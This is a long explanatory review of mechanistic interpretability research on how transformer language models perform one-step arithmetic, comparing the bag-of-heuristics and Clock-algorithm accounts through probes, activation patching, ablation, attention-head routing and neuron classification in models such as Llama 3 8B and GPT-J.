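# Bag-of-Heuristics and Single-Algorithm Explanations of Arithmetic in Language Models

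## The question, the models and the tools

A large language model given the text "226 - 68 =" can produce 158 as its next piece of text, without writing out any steps. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks, studies how it does this. Researchers can read and alter every number inside an open model, so in principle they can settle such questions by experiment, but they have reached different conclusions about how models do arithmetic.

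Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used the subtraction 226 - 68 as their running example. They concluded that the model combines many narrow numerical rules, a "bag of heuristics", each of which slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied much the same models but concluded that they use a single procedure, the Clock algorithm, which represents numbers as points on circles and adds them by adding angles. They tested this procedure in detail on sums of two numbers below 100. For subtraction, they showed only that the same representation of numbers plays a causal role, so the two papers can't be compared directly on 226 - 68.

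### Four claims about unseen problems

The dispute depends on the difference between a heuristic and an algorithm, which everyday usage blurs. A model that uses a bag of heuristics should behave differently on problems absent from its training data than a model that uses a single algorithm.

Memorisation means the model stores questions with their answers, such as "226 - 68" with "158". That pair doesn't help with 227 - 68, and the model can only guess the answer to any problem it hasn't stored.

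A heuristic is a rule that covers a class of inputs and narrows down the answer without determining it. "An even number minus an even number is even" holds for 226 - 68 and every other such pair, seen or unseen, but it eliminates only half of the whole numbers as possible answers.

An ensemble of heuristics combines many rules of this kind. Suppose one rule favours results between 150 and 180, another favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 after division by 3. The first two rules together leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 also fits the third. The ensemble solves an unseen problem if enough rules cover it and respond correctly, and fails otherwise, so its accuracy may well be uneven across inputs.

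A single algorithm carries out the same steps on every input in its range. Column subtraction with borrowing, as taught in school, is an example. A model that runs such an algorithm should process a new pair of numbers the same way as a familiar one, and its errors should come from carrying out the steps imprecisely or from inputs outside the range.

Nikankin and colleagues place their finding between memorisation and algorithm, arguing that models memorise rules rather than individual sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock could be one method in an ensemble, so the two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between them, so the evidence has to come from inside the model. There are only 10,000 ordered sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A model trained on a large slice of the internet has probably seen many of them, and a large enough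 collection of rules would get every one right.

### The parts of a transformer

All the models at issue are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, the units of text that it reads, and turns each token into a long vector (4,096 numbers in GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that features in much of this research). In Llama 3 8B, "226 - 68 =" makes four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream, which Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, describe as the model's running state for that token. In symbols,

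$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what the attention part of the layer adds, and $m_i^{l}$ is what its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, adds.

Attention consists of separate heads, and GPT-J has 16 per layer, or 448 in all. A head copies information only from earlier positions to later ones, so at the position of 226 the model cannot yet use 68. The model predicts the answer at the last token, "=", so attention heads have to bring the operands there, or something computed from them at earlier positions.

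The MLP works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, 16,384 per layer in GPT-J. Neuron $n$ computes a single number from the vector at that position, its activation $\alpha_n$, and comes with a fixed vector $v_n$, its value vector. Leaving out constant terms, the MLP's output is the sum

$$m = \sum_n \alpha_n v_n$$

A neuron with an activation of 2 adds twice its value vector, and a neuron with an activation of 0 adds nothing. Because the layer sums these contributions, a researcher can delete one neuron's contribution without changing the rest of that layer's output. The Llama models compute the activation $\alpha_n$ by multiplying two terms (a "gated" MLP). GPT-J and Pythia, another open model, use a simpler formula, but the sum has the same form in all of these models.

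After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. Normalising the logits turns them into probabilities. If "158" has the highest logit at the last token, 158 is the model's most probable answer.

### Why the numbers stop at 999

Most of the experiments use whole numbers that are single tokens, both in the problem and in the answer. The calculation then ends in one prediction at one position, so researchers know where to look for it. How large the numbers can be depends on the model's vocabulary. Kantamneni and Tegmark put the limit at 361 for GPT-J, 557 for Pythia-6.9B and 999 for Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Nikankin and colleagues used a limit of 520 for both GPT-J and Pythia.

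Llama 3.1 8B splits numbers of more than three digits into groups of three, starting from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into that model. So 1234 becomes 123 and 4, while 12345 becomes 123 and 45, and the same token 123 counts tens in the first number and hundreds in the second.

Some model families give every digit its own token. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists Qwen, PaLM and the early Llama models among them. It contrasts them with newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models, which have a token for each number of up to three digits. A digit-by-digit model never receives 226 as one vector, and it needs three predictions to write 158. For this reason, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, leaves Gemma and Qwen out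 of its comparison of arithmetic circuits. Nikankin and colleagues warn that analyzing such models might lead to different conclusions, since the methods people learn at school depend on separating the digits.

### Reading what a model represents

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's internal vectors. The probes of Nikankin and colleagues classified the vector at "=" after a certain layer as one of 1,000 possible answers, such as 158. A probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role.

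The logit lens needs no training and applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate vector, as if the model had to answer at that layer. For example, the vector at "=" might have 158 as its top-ranked token several layers before the end. Applied to a neuron's value vector, the lens shows which number tokens that neuron promotes. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first early on, and that the model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

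### Changing activations

Researchers intervene on a model's internal values to find out which ones it uses. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt and save these values, then run it on another prompt and replace one component's value with the saved one. Nikankin and colleagues saved activations from prompts such as "21 + 17 =" and inserted them, one component at a time, into the run on "226 - 68 =". If the probability of 158 falls and that of 38 rises, the component matters to the calculation.

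Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a patch detects only what differs between the two prompts. Pairing 226 - 68 with 226 + 68 finds components sensitive to the operator, and pairing it with 226 - 67 finds components sensitive to the second operand. Inserting values from an altered prompt into the original run tests whether a component is necessary for the answer, while inserting values from the original prompt into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. The two tests can give different results. If either of two neurons is enough to produce 158, removing one changes nothing, so testing neurons for necessity one at a time misses both. An ensemble of overlapping rules should show this kind of redundancy, so a small effect from removing a single neuron is weak evidence that the neuron is unused.

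Ablation doesn't need a second prompt. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the component's average over many prompts. If a head carries the number 68 to "=", replacing its output with the average over all subtractions removes the 68 but keeps whatever subtractions have in common. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, consider mean ablation more principled. Zero is an arbitrary value that can push a model into states it never normally enters, so a wrong answer may be due more to that disruption than to the loss of the 68.

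Ablation also provides a way to grade a circuit, the subset of components that supposedly accounts for a behaviour. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and compute its faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains:

$$F(c) = \frac{m(c) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a measure of performance (no longer the MLP output), $c$ is the circuit, $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model on that measure, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated model.

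Faithfulness scores depend on how the model's output is measured. Nikankin and colleagues divide the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token, while Mueller and colleagues take the difference between the logits of two competing answers. Suppose that, with everything outside the circuit ablated, the correct answer, 158, gets a logit of 19 but 168 gets the highest logit, 20. Nikankin and colleagues' ratio is then 0.95. If the ratio is 0.4 with the whole model ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is (0.95 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.92, even though its answer is wrong. A faithfulness of 0.92 therefore does not guarantee that 92 percent of answers are right. Miller and colleagues re-examined published circuits for language tasks and found that scores also changed with seemingly minor details of the ablation, which makes it risky to compare figures across papers.

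Patching establishes that a component matters, while an interchange intervention tests a claim about what the component holds. The researcher writes down a proposed algorithm with named intermediate variables, then swaps the matching internal values between two prompts and checks whether the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network adds 1, 2 and 3, supposedly by computing 1 + 2 first. If the researcher replaces that intermediate value with its counterpart from a run on 4, 5 and 6, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

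Mueller and colleagues apply the idea to carrying. The sum 17 + 25 carries a one and 30 + 47 does not, so copying the supposed carry value from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. A model is unlikely to give that particular wrong answer by accident, so a correct prediction is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions that produce the predicted answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a trained search for the carry value reached 65 percent at its best layer. The model may often handle carries in some other way, or the search may have found the wrong directions in the vector, and the score does not distinguish between these explanations.

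### What the evidence covers

Nearly all the evidence concerns answers a model gives in one step, and most of it comes from open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters released between 2021 and 2025. Nikankin and colleagues included a 70-billion-parameter Llama, as did *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a study of digit-wise processing. More recent work has used small models. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), for example, covers Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. One-step accuracy varies widely across the open models tested.

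| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 80.5% | – | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
| Pythia-6.9B | 77.2% | – | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.0% | – | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 88% | Mueller and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | *Modular Arithmetic* |
| OLMo 2 7B | 99.0% | 99.5% | *Modular Arithmetic* |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.5% | 99.5% | *Modular Arithmetic* |
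| Gemma 2 2B | 65% | 43% | Mueller and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 37% | 29% | Mueller and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Small | 0% | 10% | Mueller and colleagues |

Studies use different prompts, and the wording affects the results. Kantamneni and Tegmark got much better results after adding instructions to the bare "a + b =". Patching experiments also tend to keep only the problems that the model answers correctly, so they provide less evidence about how it produces wrong answers than right ones.

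None of this measures what current frontier models can do with written reasoning or tools. Written reasoning lets a model split a long calculation into short steps and read back its intermediate results. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that GPT-5 got 97.8 percent of multiplications right with maximal reasoning and 14.2 percent with minimal reasoning. For addition, the figures were 98.4 and 76.6 percent. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested frontier models that were told to write only the answer, and all but one, which had a code tool, lost accuracy as the numbers grew longer. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) instead let each model reason in up to 32,768 tokens of output on 220 problems, including sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of 20-digit numbers. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217 of them, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved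 207.

Models have also become better at answering without written reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimate that GPT-5.5, answering directly, correctly answers half of the questions that take a person about three minutes, and that this time has doubled roughly every year since 2019 for frontier models. The mechanism that produces 158 in a model of 8 billion parameters may therefore differ from the one in a much larger model from 2026.

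## Interventions on attention: how the operands reach the last token

Researchers have traced how attention moves the operands to the last token in several open models, and their findings largely agree. The dispute is about the calculation that follows, so the main question here is how much the attention findings reveal about that calculation.

### Separating the operands from the answer

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced the route first, mainly in GPT-J. They used activation patching between pairs of questions, such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?", that differ only in their operands. They patched every attention layer and every MLP at every position, one at a time, and gave each a score, its indirect effect, which simplifies to

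$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q(r)}{p(r)} + \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\right) - 1$$

Here $r$ is the answer to the question that supplied the patch, $s$ is the answer to the second question, and $p$ and $q$ are the model's probabilities before and after the patch. The score rises if the patch makes $r$ more likely or $s$ less likely, and it is 0 if the patch changes nothing.

High scores appeared in the first MLP at the operand positions, in attention at the last token (layers 11 to 18), and in the MLPs at the last token around layer 20. A component with a high score at the last token may carry the operands or hold the answer, because a patch between two random sums changes both.

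Stolfo and colleagues therefore added a control in which the operands differ but the result does not, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. If an MLP holds only the answer, the patch replaces 32 with 32 and should have little effect. If an attention layer carries operands, the patch should still disrupt the prediction, because the model may combine operands from the two sums.

When the result varied, the last-token MLPs in the second half of GPT-J accounted for 40.2 percent of the total effect of all MLPs (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 4.4 percent when the result stayed the same. The share fell similarly in Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. The effect of attention kept the same shape in both conditions, peaking at layer 13. This is good evidence that attention carries the operands and that the later MLPs produce something specific to the answer. But the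 control doesn't show whether those MLPs calculate the answer or look it up in a table.

### The heads that carry the operands

Stolfo and colleagues treated each attention layer as a whole. In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied the 1,024 heads of LLaMA 2 7B individually. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with no calculation, such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to" in place of "42 plus 34 is equal to". Fewer than 5 percent of heads mattered, most of them in layers 12 to 17. Patching head 22 of layer 12 lowered the logit of the correct answer by 14 percent. That head and head 11 of layer 13 attended mainly to the numbers, while two others attended to the operator. Disabling the key heads cut accuracy by about 70 percent, while disabling randomly chosen heads changed it by at most about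 2 percent.

The pattern is simpler in Llama 3 8B, where Nikankin and colleagues found three heads that matter for all four operations, each of which attends to a single token. In "226 - 68 =", head 21 of layer 16 (L16H21, counting from zero) attends to 226, L15H13 to 68 and L2H2 to the minus sign. Because 68 comes after 226, L15H13 could in principle copy a partial result of the subtraction from the position of 68. To check, Nikankin and colleagues blocked all attention into the position each head reads from, in the layers before that head. The circuit performed as well as before, so the only information L15H13 has to copy from that position is the 68 itself.

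A faithful circuit needed six attention heads for addition, subtraction and division, but 20 for multiplication, some as late as layer 22.

*Modular Arithmetic* located the same entry points in Llama 3 8B by swapping whole attention outputs between sums. The second operand enters the last token at layer 15 and the first at layer 16. In OLMo 2 7B, both operands begin to enter at layer 17 when the model does addition.

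Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, applied the logit lens to the last token of the open model GPT-NeoX-20B. The first operand was the top-ranked token after at least one attention layer in 49 percent of prompts, and the second in 45 percent. Neither was top-ranked after any MLP. GPT-2 XL, which cannot do these sums, did not show this difference between attention and MLP layers. The logit lens probably misses much of what the attention heads carry, though. The plus sign became a consistent top-ranked token only at layer 37, but replacing the attention output of layer 14 with the output from a subtraction prompt lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30 percent.

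### How little attention is enough

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) asked how much attention they could remove from Llama 3 8B before it could no longer calculate. They worked with numbers from 0 to 100 and began with sums of three numbers, such as 42 + 20 + 15.

Their first technique, context-aware mean ablation, removes what a position has learned about the other numbers in the early layers. For the 20 in this sum, they ran the model on many sums with 20 in second place and random numbers before it, and averaged the vectors at that position:

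$$\tilde{x}_t^{(L)} = \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{(L)} \mid \text{the token at position } t\right]$$

Here $x_t^{(L)}$ is the vector at position $t$ after the first $L$ layers, and the average runs over prompts of the same task. The average still reflects that the token is 20 and that it stands in an addition, but not that the first number was 42. The last token is the same in every prompt, so its average doesn't encode any particular number. The operators stay fixed, so the averages preserve which operation to perform, which is why the method can skip layer 2, where L2H2 fetches the operator, without harm.

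The second technique, attention-based peeking, restricts attention in later layers. It sets the attention score between two positions to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. Each position can still attend to itself and to the beginning-of-sequence token. Blocking attention to that token severely degrades the model's performance.

With these tools, Mamidanna and colleagues pruned the model in three steps. Averaging away the first 15 layers (0 to 14) did not hurt performance on A + B + C, but including layer 15 made it collapse. They then stopped every position except the last from attending to any other, which also did not hurt performance. Finally, they let the last token attend to the numbers only in layers 15 and 16, after which it had to finish the calculation alone.

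They define faithfulness as the share of problems the full model gets right that the pruned model also gets right. This measure counts correct answers rather than comparing logits.

| Task | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Pythia-6.9B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 0.995 | 0.995 | – | – |
| A + B − C | 0.944 | 0.974 | – | – |
| A − B + C | 0.312 | 0.967 | – | – |
| A − B − C | 0.995 | 0.983 | – | – |
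| A + B | 0.854 | 0.771 | 0.620 | 0.647 |
| A − B | 0.987 | 0.889 | 0.551 | 0.506 |
| A × B | 0.710 | 0.503 | 0.780 | 0.794 |
| A ÷ B | 0.887 | 0.779 | 0.490 | 0.440 |

The low score on A − B + C may be weak evidence about routing, since the full Llama 3 8B solves only 29.6 percent of those problems. Faithfulness on A + B is 0.854, but it rises to 1.000 when the prompt is "The sum of A and B is". The score of 0.710 on A × B is consistent with the finding that multiplication uses attention heads after layer 16.

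Pythia and GPT-J need more than two layers to move the operands to the last token, and the transfer has to start earlier. In the best pruned versions, the last token can read the other positions for seven layers in Pythia and eight in GPT-J, but the models still lose between a fifth and more than half of their correct answers. The two-layer transfer therefore describes the Llama 3 models and may not hold for transformers in general.

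Few of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 matter. Mamidanna and colleagues removed them one at a time, always choosing the head whose removal hurt least. On A + B + C, the pruned model kept 95.5 percent accuracy after losing 59 heads, and the full model kept 98.8 percent after losing the same number. The five heads left in the pruned model included L16H21, L15H13 and L15H3, which attend to the first, second and third number. Two of these are the operand heads that Nikankin and colleagues had found by a different method.

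The pruned model fails almost completely when the numbers appear in a story or a program. Its faithfulness is 0.005 on "John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have" and 0.001 on a line of Python that assigns two variables and prints their sum. The full model solves more than 99 percent of both. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model needs further components to interpret such prompts. In the Python case, for example, it must match each number to its variable, and pruning may cut the connections that do this.

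The operand heads may still take part in such problems. When Zhang and colleagues disabled the key heads of LLaMA 2 7B, its accuracy on SVAMP, a set of short word problems, fell from 34.7 to 11.8 percent. A near-zero score can also come from the method. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four simpler ways of skipping the early layers, such as running each token through them on its own, and all four scored zero even on plain sums that the model can demonstrably solve without early transfer.

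### Three programs behind the same heads

Simple routing of the operands to the last token doesn't imply that the model adds them with a simple algorithm. Suppose a toy model adds two numbers from 0 to 99. One head delivers the first number, $a$, to the last token and another delivers the second, $b$, each as a list of 100 entries with a 1 in the number's place and 0 everywhere else. At least three quite different programs could compute the sum from these two lists.

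This program is a lookup table with 10,000 neurons, one for each ordered pair of operands. The neuron for 37 and 45 fires when its two entries add up to more than 1, and it promotes 82.

**Angle addition.** This program places numbers on a circle with 200 positions, 1.8 degrees apart, so 37 sits at 66.6 degrees and 45 at 81 degrees. Its neurons multiply sines and cosines, using identities such as

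$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

The result is the point at 147.6 degrees, the position of 82. The closer a possible answer is to that point, the higher its score.

The voting program counts votes from 120 rules. A hundred rules concern last digits. For example, if $a$ ends in 7 and $b$ ends in 5, one rule adds a vote to every answer that ends in 2. The other twenty concern size. For example, if the sum lies between 80 and 89, one rule adds a vote to every answer in that range. When both of these rules apply, 82 is the only answer that gets a vote from each.

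All three programs get all 10,000 sums right, with exactly the same attention. Patching the heads doesn't separate them either. If the second head delivers 46 in place of 45, all three answer 83. In general, the output of such a model is

$$g(u(a), v(b))$$

where $u$ and $v$ describe what the heads deliver and $g$ is everything that happens afterwards. Swapping a head's output between prompts only gives $g$ another ordinary pair of numbers, on which every correct $g$ agrees.

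Mean ablation would distinguish the three programs, but only if researchers recorded which wrong answers appear. Replacing the second head's output with its average puts 0.01 in each of the 100 entries. With $a$ = 37, the lookup table then weakly promotes every answer from 37 to 136 equally. Angle addition behaves as if $b$ were 49.5, so 86 and 87 score highest. The voting rules no longer favour any last digit, and if the size rules work by adding magnitudes, all the answers from 80 to 89 tie. The head-removal experiments report the drop in accuracy, which looks much the same for all three programs.

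There are already competing accounts of $g$ in Llama 3 8B. One is the bag of heuristics. Another comes from *Modular Arithmetic*, which starts from the same two entry layers and finds groups of neurons that each handle one digit of the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose the Clock for Llama 3.1 8B. That model keeps nearly all its accuracy on A + B + C when pruned so that transfer happens only in the same two layers.

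In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with random attention weights that were fixed before training and identical for every input. Separately trained models reached 100 percent on adding ten-digit numbers, on addition modulo 599 (keeping only the remainder after division by 599) and on memorising 262,144 random associations. The models could therefore calculate and memorise without learning an attention pattern for either task. The same design scored only 11 percent on retrieval, where the model has to look up the value paired with a given key, because the position it needs to read changes with the input. A standard transformer scored 100 percent on that task.

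*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) separates routing from calculation in a two-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 59. The problems give the numbers either directly or through variables, as in "c=1, b=17, b+19". In both cases, attention finds the two numbers, and the MLP receives a vector for the first plus a vector for the second. When Exoo and colleagues fed these vector sums straight into the MLP, bypassing attention, it gave the right answer for 99.94 percent of pairs. The attention pattern alone would have fitted a lookup table equally well. They recognised a trigonometric method because the inputs to the MLP's neurons matched a sum of two cosines.

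### What the signature rules out

A model could solve 42 + 20 + 15 by computing 62 at the position of the 20, where both numbers are available, and then sending 62 to the last token. The pruned Llama 3 8B cannot do this because its earlier positions receive no information about each other's numbers, yet it keeps 99.5 percent of its correct answers. This task therefore doesn't require partial sums at earlier positions, though the full model might still compute them redundantly.

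Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, used two-step problems to test whether an intact model, Qwen2.5-7B, carries an intermediate result forward through the positions before the answer. The first equation gives $b$ as the sum or difference of two digits, and the answer is a third digit plus or minus $b$. At all five positions between the first equation and the position where the model gives its answer, Merin replaced the entire vector at every layer with vectors from another problem. If those positions carried $b$ forward, the answer should have changed in a predictable way. It did so in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of pairs of problems, compared with 88 to 90 percent when Merin replaced the vector at one of the digits.

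A second version of the test could also detect a finished answer being carried to the answer position. It gave a figure of about 8 percent, mostly from the "=" just before that position, so the model may start forming the answer slightly early. Merin also points out that reading the digits this late is compatible with a memorised table of all three digits.

Intermediate results can still form at the last token after the operands reach it. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) looked for them in Llama 3.2 3B, using calculations with more than one operator. Under the logit lens, the intermediate result became the top-ranked token between layers 16 and 27 in 63.6 percent of 4,401 prompts. In each of those prompts, an MLP moved it to the top rank.

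The two-layer window also limits how long the calculation can be. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and in the pruned version both operands of a sum such as 37 + 45 are present at the last token only from layer 16. That leaves 16 MLPs to combine them, and the last token cannot attend to the operands again. A procedure with more than 16 successive steps, each using one MLP, would not fit. The three toy programs would fit, and so would column addition of three-digit numbers.

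### When attention could itself compute

The toy model assumes that the heads deliver $a$ and $b$ in the same way on every prompt, but this may not be true in a real model. Each head multiplies a copied vector by an attention weight and adds the result to the last token. The weight depends partly on what the last token already contains. In Llama 3 8B, the second operand arrives at layer 15, so the last token may already hold 68 when L16H21 attends to 226 one layer later. The weight on 226 could then vary with 68, in which case the head would multiply a quantity that depends on one operand by a quantity that depends on the other, much as angle addition requires.

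Attention takes part in the calculation in some small models trained on modular addition, and Kantamneni and Tegmark describe heads in GPT-J that work with the sum. For Llama 3 8B, both Nikankin and colleagues and Mamidanna and colleagues average attention patterns over many prompts, which would hide any variation between prompts. A direct test would fix the attention weights of L15H13 and L16H21 at their averages and leave the copied vectors unchanged. If accuracy held up, those two heads would only be copying the operands to the last token.

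## Single-neuron experiments: the evidence for a bag of heuristics

Once the operands reach the last token, the MLPs there compute the answer. Nikankin and colleagues examined these MLPs neuron by neuron, and their results are the main evidence for a bag of heuristics. The experiments show which neurons matter and roughly what makes them fire. They provide much less evidence that the neurons work independently, as the word "bag" implies.

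### Narrowing the search to 3,200 neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave each model prompts such as "226 - 68 =", with operands from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operators. Division meant integer division, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. They left out worked examples because a model may use extra components to read them.

Nikankin and colleagues first used patching to find a circuit in Llama 3 8B, consisting of a few attention heads and all the MLPs. Its faithfulness was 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction, 0.90 for multiplication and 0.96 for division. They report an average of 0.96, although these four figures average 0.95.

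Nikankin and colleagues then used linear probes to find where the answer appears. The probes recovered it accurately only at the last token and only starting at layer 16, where the first operand also arrives. The answer became readable at layer 39 of 80 in Llama 3 70B, 14 of 32 in Pythia and 17 of 28 in GPT-J. From layer 16 on, the circuit consists almost entirely of MLPs, so they concluded that these MLPs write the answer.

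The probes don't prove that Llama 3 8B has finished the calculation by layer 16, because a linear probe can subtract. Suppose the vector at "=" contained only the sizes of the two operands, $a$ and $b$. A probe could give each possible answer $r$ the score

$$2r(a-b) - r^2 = (a-b)^2 - (r-(a-b))^2$$

The left-hand side is linear in $a$ and $b$, so a linear probe can compute it, and the right-hand side shows that the score is highest when $r = a - b$. For 226 - 68, the score is 24,964 for 158 and 24,963 for both 157 and 159, so the vector would have to encode the operands very precisely for this to work. Still, patching provides stronger evidence that the later MLPs do the calculation.

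Nikankin and colleagues next patched the neurons one at a time and found that few had much effect. For each operator, they kept the 200 neurons with the highest average effect in each of the last 16 layers, about 1.5 percent of each layer, and set the other neurons in those layers to their average values. Faithfulness remained high, and they went on to classify these 3,200 neurons per operator. This test left the earlier MLPs intact, but in a separate test, about 1 percent of the neurons in the first MLP were also enough.

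This result is evidence against a simple lookup table. Operands from 0 to 300 make 90,601 different additions, far too many for 3,200 neurons to handle one each. A neuron that fired for only one sum would have almost no average effect across prompts, so it would not rank in the top 200. The circuit performs well without such neurons.

The important neurons differ between operators, but perhaps less than Nikankin and colleagues suggest. They say that roughly 45 percent of each operator's neurons are unique to it. This figure seems to come from the average overlap between two operators' sets, which they calculate as 54 percent by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. For two sets of 3,200 neurons, a 54 percent overlap means they share about 2,240, or 70 percent of each set. Many of the neurons important for subtraction therefore seem to serve other operations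 too.

### The neurons behind 226 - 68

For each important neuron, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation at "=" for every pair of operands, as a heat map with one operand on each axis. They also read the neuron's value vector with the logit lens. We can use their examples to follow "226 - 68 =" through several neurons of Llama 3 8B.

The first MLP processes each number separately, before any attention head has moved information between them. Its neuron 7101 fires for numbers greater than 100, such as 226, and its neuron 8969 fires for numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that this MLP adds such features to each number's vector, and that later neurons use them after attention heads copy them to "=".

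In layer 16, neuron 360 fires when the second operand ends in 8. The number tokens it promotes most are 369, 271, 761, 762 and 522, which have no obvious connection with 8 or with each other. Nikankin and colleagues call this an indirect heuristic. Such a neuron's activation depends on one operand, and its value vector often encodes features for later layers instead of possible answers. The model cannot determine the answer's last digit from the 8 alone and must combine it with the first operand.

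Neuron 12439 in layer 24 fires when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. It is a direct heuristic, because its activation depends on both operands and its value vector raises the scores of answers in that range. It raises the score of 158 relative to 148 but not relative to 168, so the model needs other neurons, such as ones that promote answers with a particular tens digit, to separate 158 from 168.

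Other important neurons should contribute little to solving 226 - 68. Neuron 1647 in layer 29 fires when the result is divisible by 8, and promotes numbers such as 192, 384 and 288. Neuron 8806 in layer 30 fires when the two operands are equal, and promotes 0. Neither condition holds for this problem.

### Sorting neurons into types

Nikankin and colleagues looked through the heat maps and identified five types of heuristic. The first three can apply to either operand or to the result.

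| Type | When the neuron fires | Versions tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | A number lies in an interval | Lengths of 10, 30, 50 and 100 (2, 10 and 100 for division) | Result between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number leaves a certain remainder | Division by 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15 | Result divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | A number fits a three-digit template | Templates with some digits left open | Second operand ends in 8 |
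| Identical operands | Both operands are equal | One version | 68 - 68 |
| Multiple results | The result is one of several unrelated numbers | Two to four numbers, division only | Result is 4, 5 or 7 |

An algorithm then compared every important neuron with every version of every type. Take the rule "the result is between 150 and 180". With operands from 0 to 300 and no negative results, there are 45,451 possible subtractions, and 4,216 of them fit the rule. The algorithm ranks all the subtractions by the neuron's activation and takes the top 4,216. Its score is the share of these that fit the rule:

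$$\text{score} = \frac{|P_{\text{rule}} \cap P_{\text{neuron}}|}{k}$$

Here $P_{\text{rule}}$ is the set of $k$ prompts that fit the rule, and $P_{\text{neuron}}$ is the set of the neuron's $k$ highest-ranked prompts. For direct heuristics, the algorithm first multiplies each activation by the value vector's logit for the correct answer, so a prompt ranks high only if the neuron also promotes that answer.

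A neuron gets the label if its score is at least 0.6, and it can get several labels. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons for each operator this way. They could not clearly identify a pattern in the others by eye. They had no correct labels to check against, so they chose the threshold by estimating by hand how many false and missed matches it would produce.

The threshold is easier to pass for broad rules than for narrow ones. A neuron that fired at random would score about 0.09 on the 150-to-180 rule, so a score of 0.6 is strong evidence of a connection. But half of all subtractions have an even first operand, so a random neuron would score 0.5 on a rule for even first operands, and a mild preference for even numbers would be enough to pass. There are also many possible matches, since the remainder type alone includes 83 conditions, each of which can apply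 to the first operand, the second operand or the result. Labelling low-effect neurons in the same way would show how much of the 91 percent is specific to high-effect neurons.

### Removing the neurons

A label describes when a neuron fires, but the neuron may have little effect on the model's answer. Nikankin and colleagues tested for an effect with two ablation experiments.

In the first experiment, the researchers removed one heuristic at a time by setting all of its neurons to zero, then measured accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not. For example, 226 - 68 fits "the first operand is even", while 227 - 68 does not. Average accuracy on the prompts that fit fell from 95 percent to 66 percent. For most heuristics, accuracy fell less on the other prompts.

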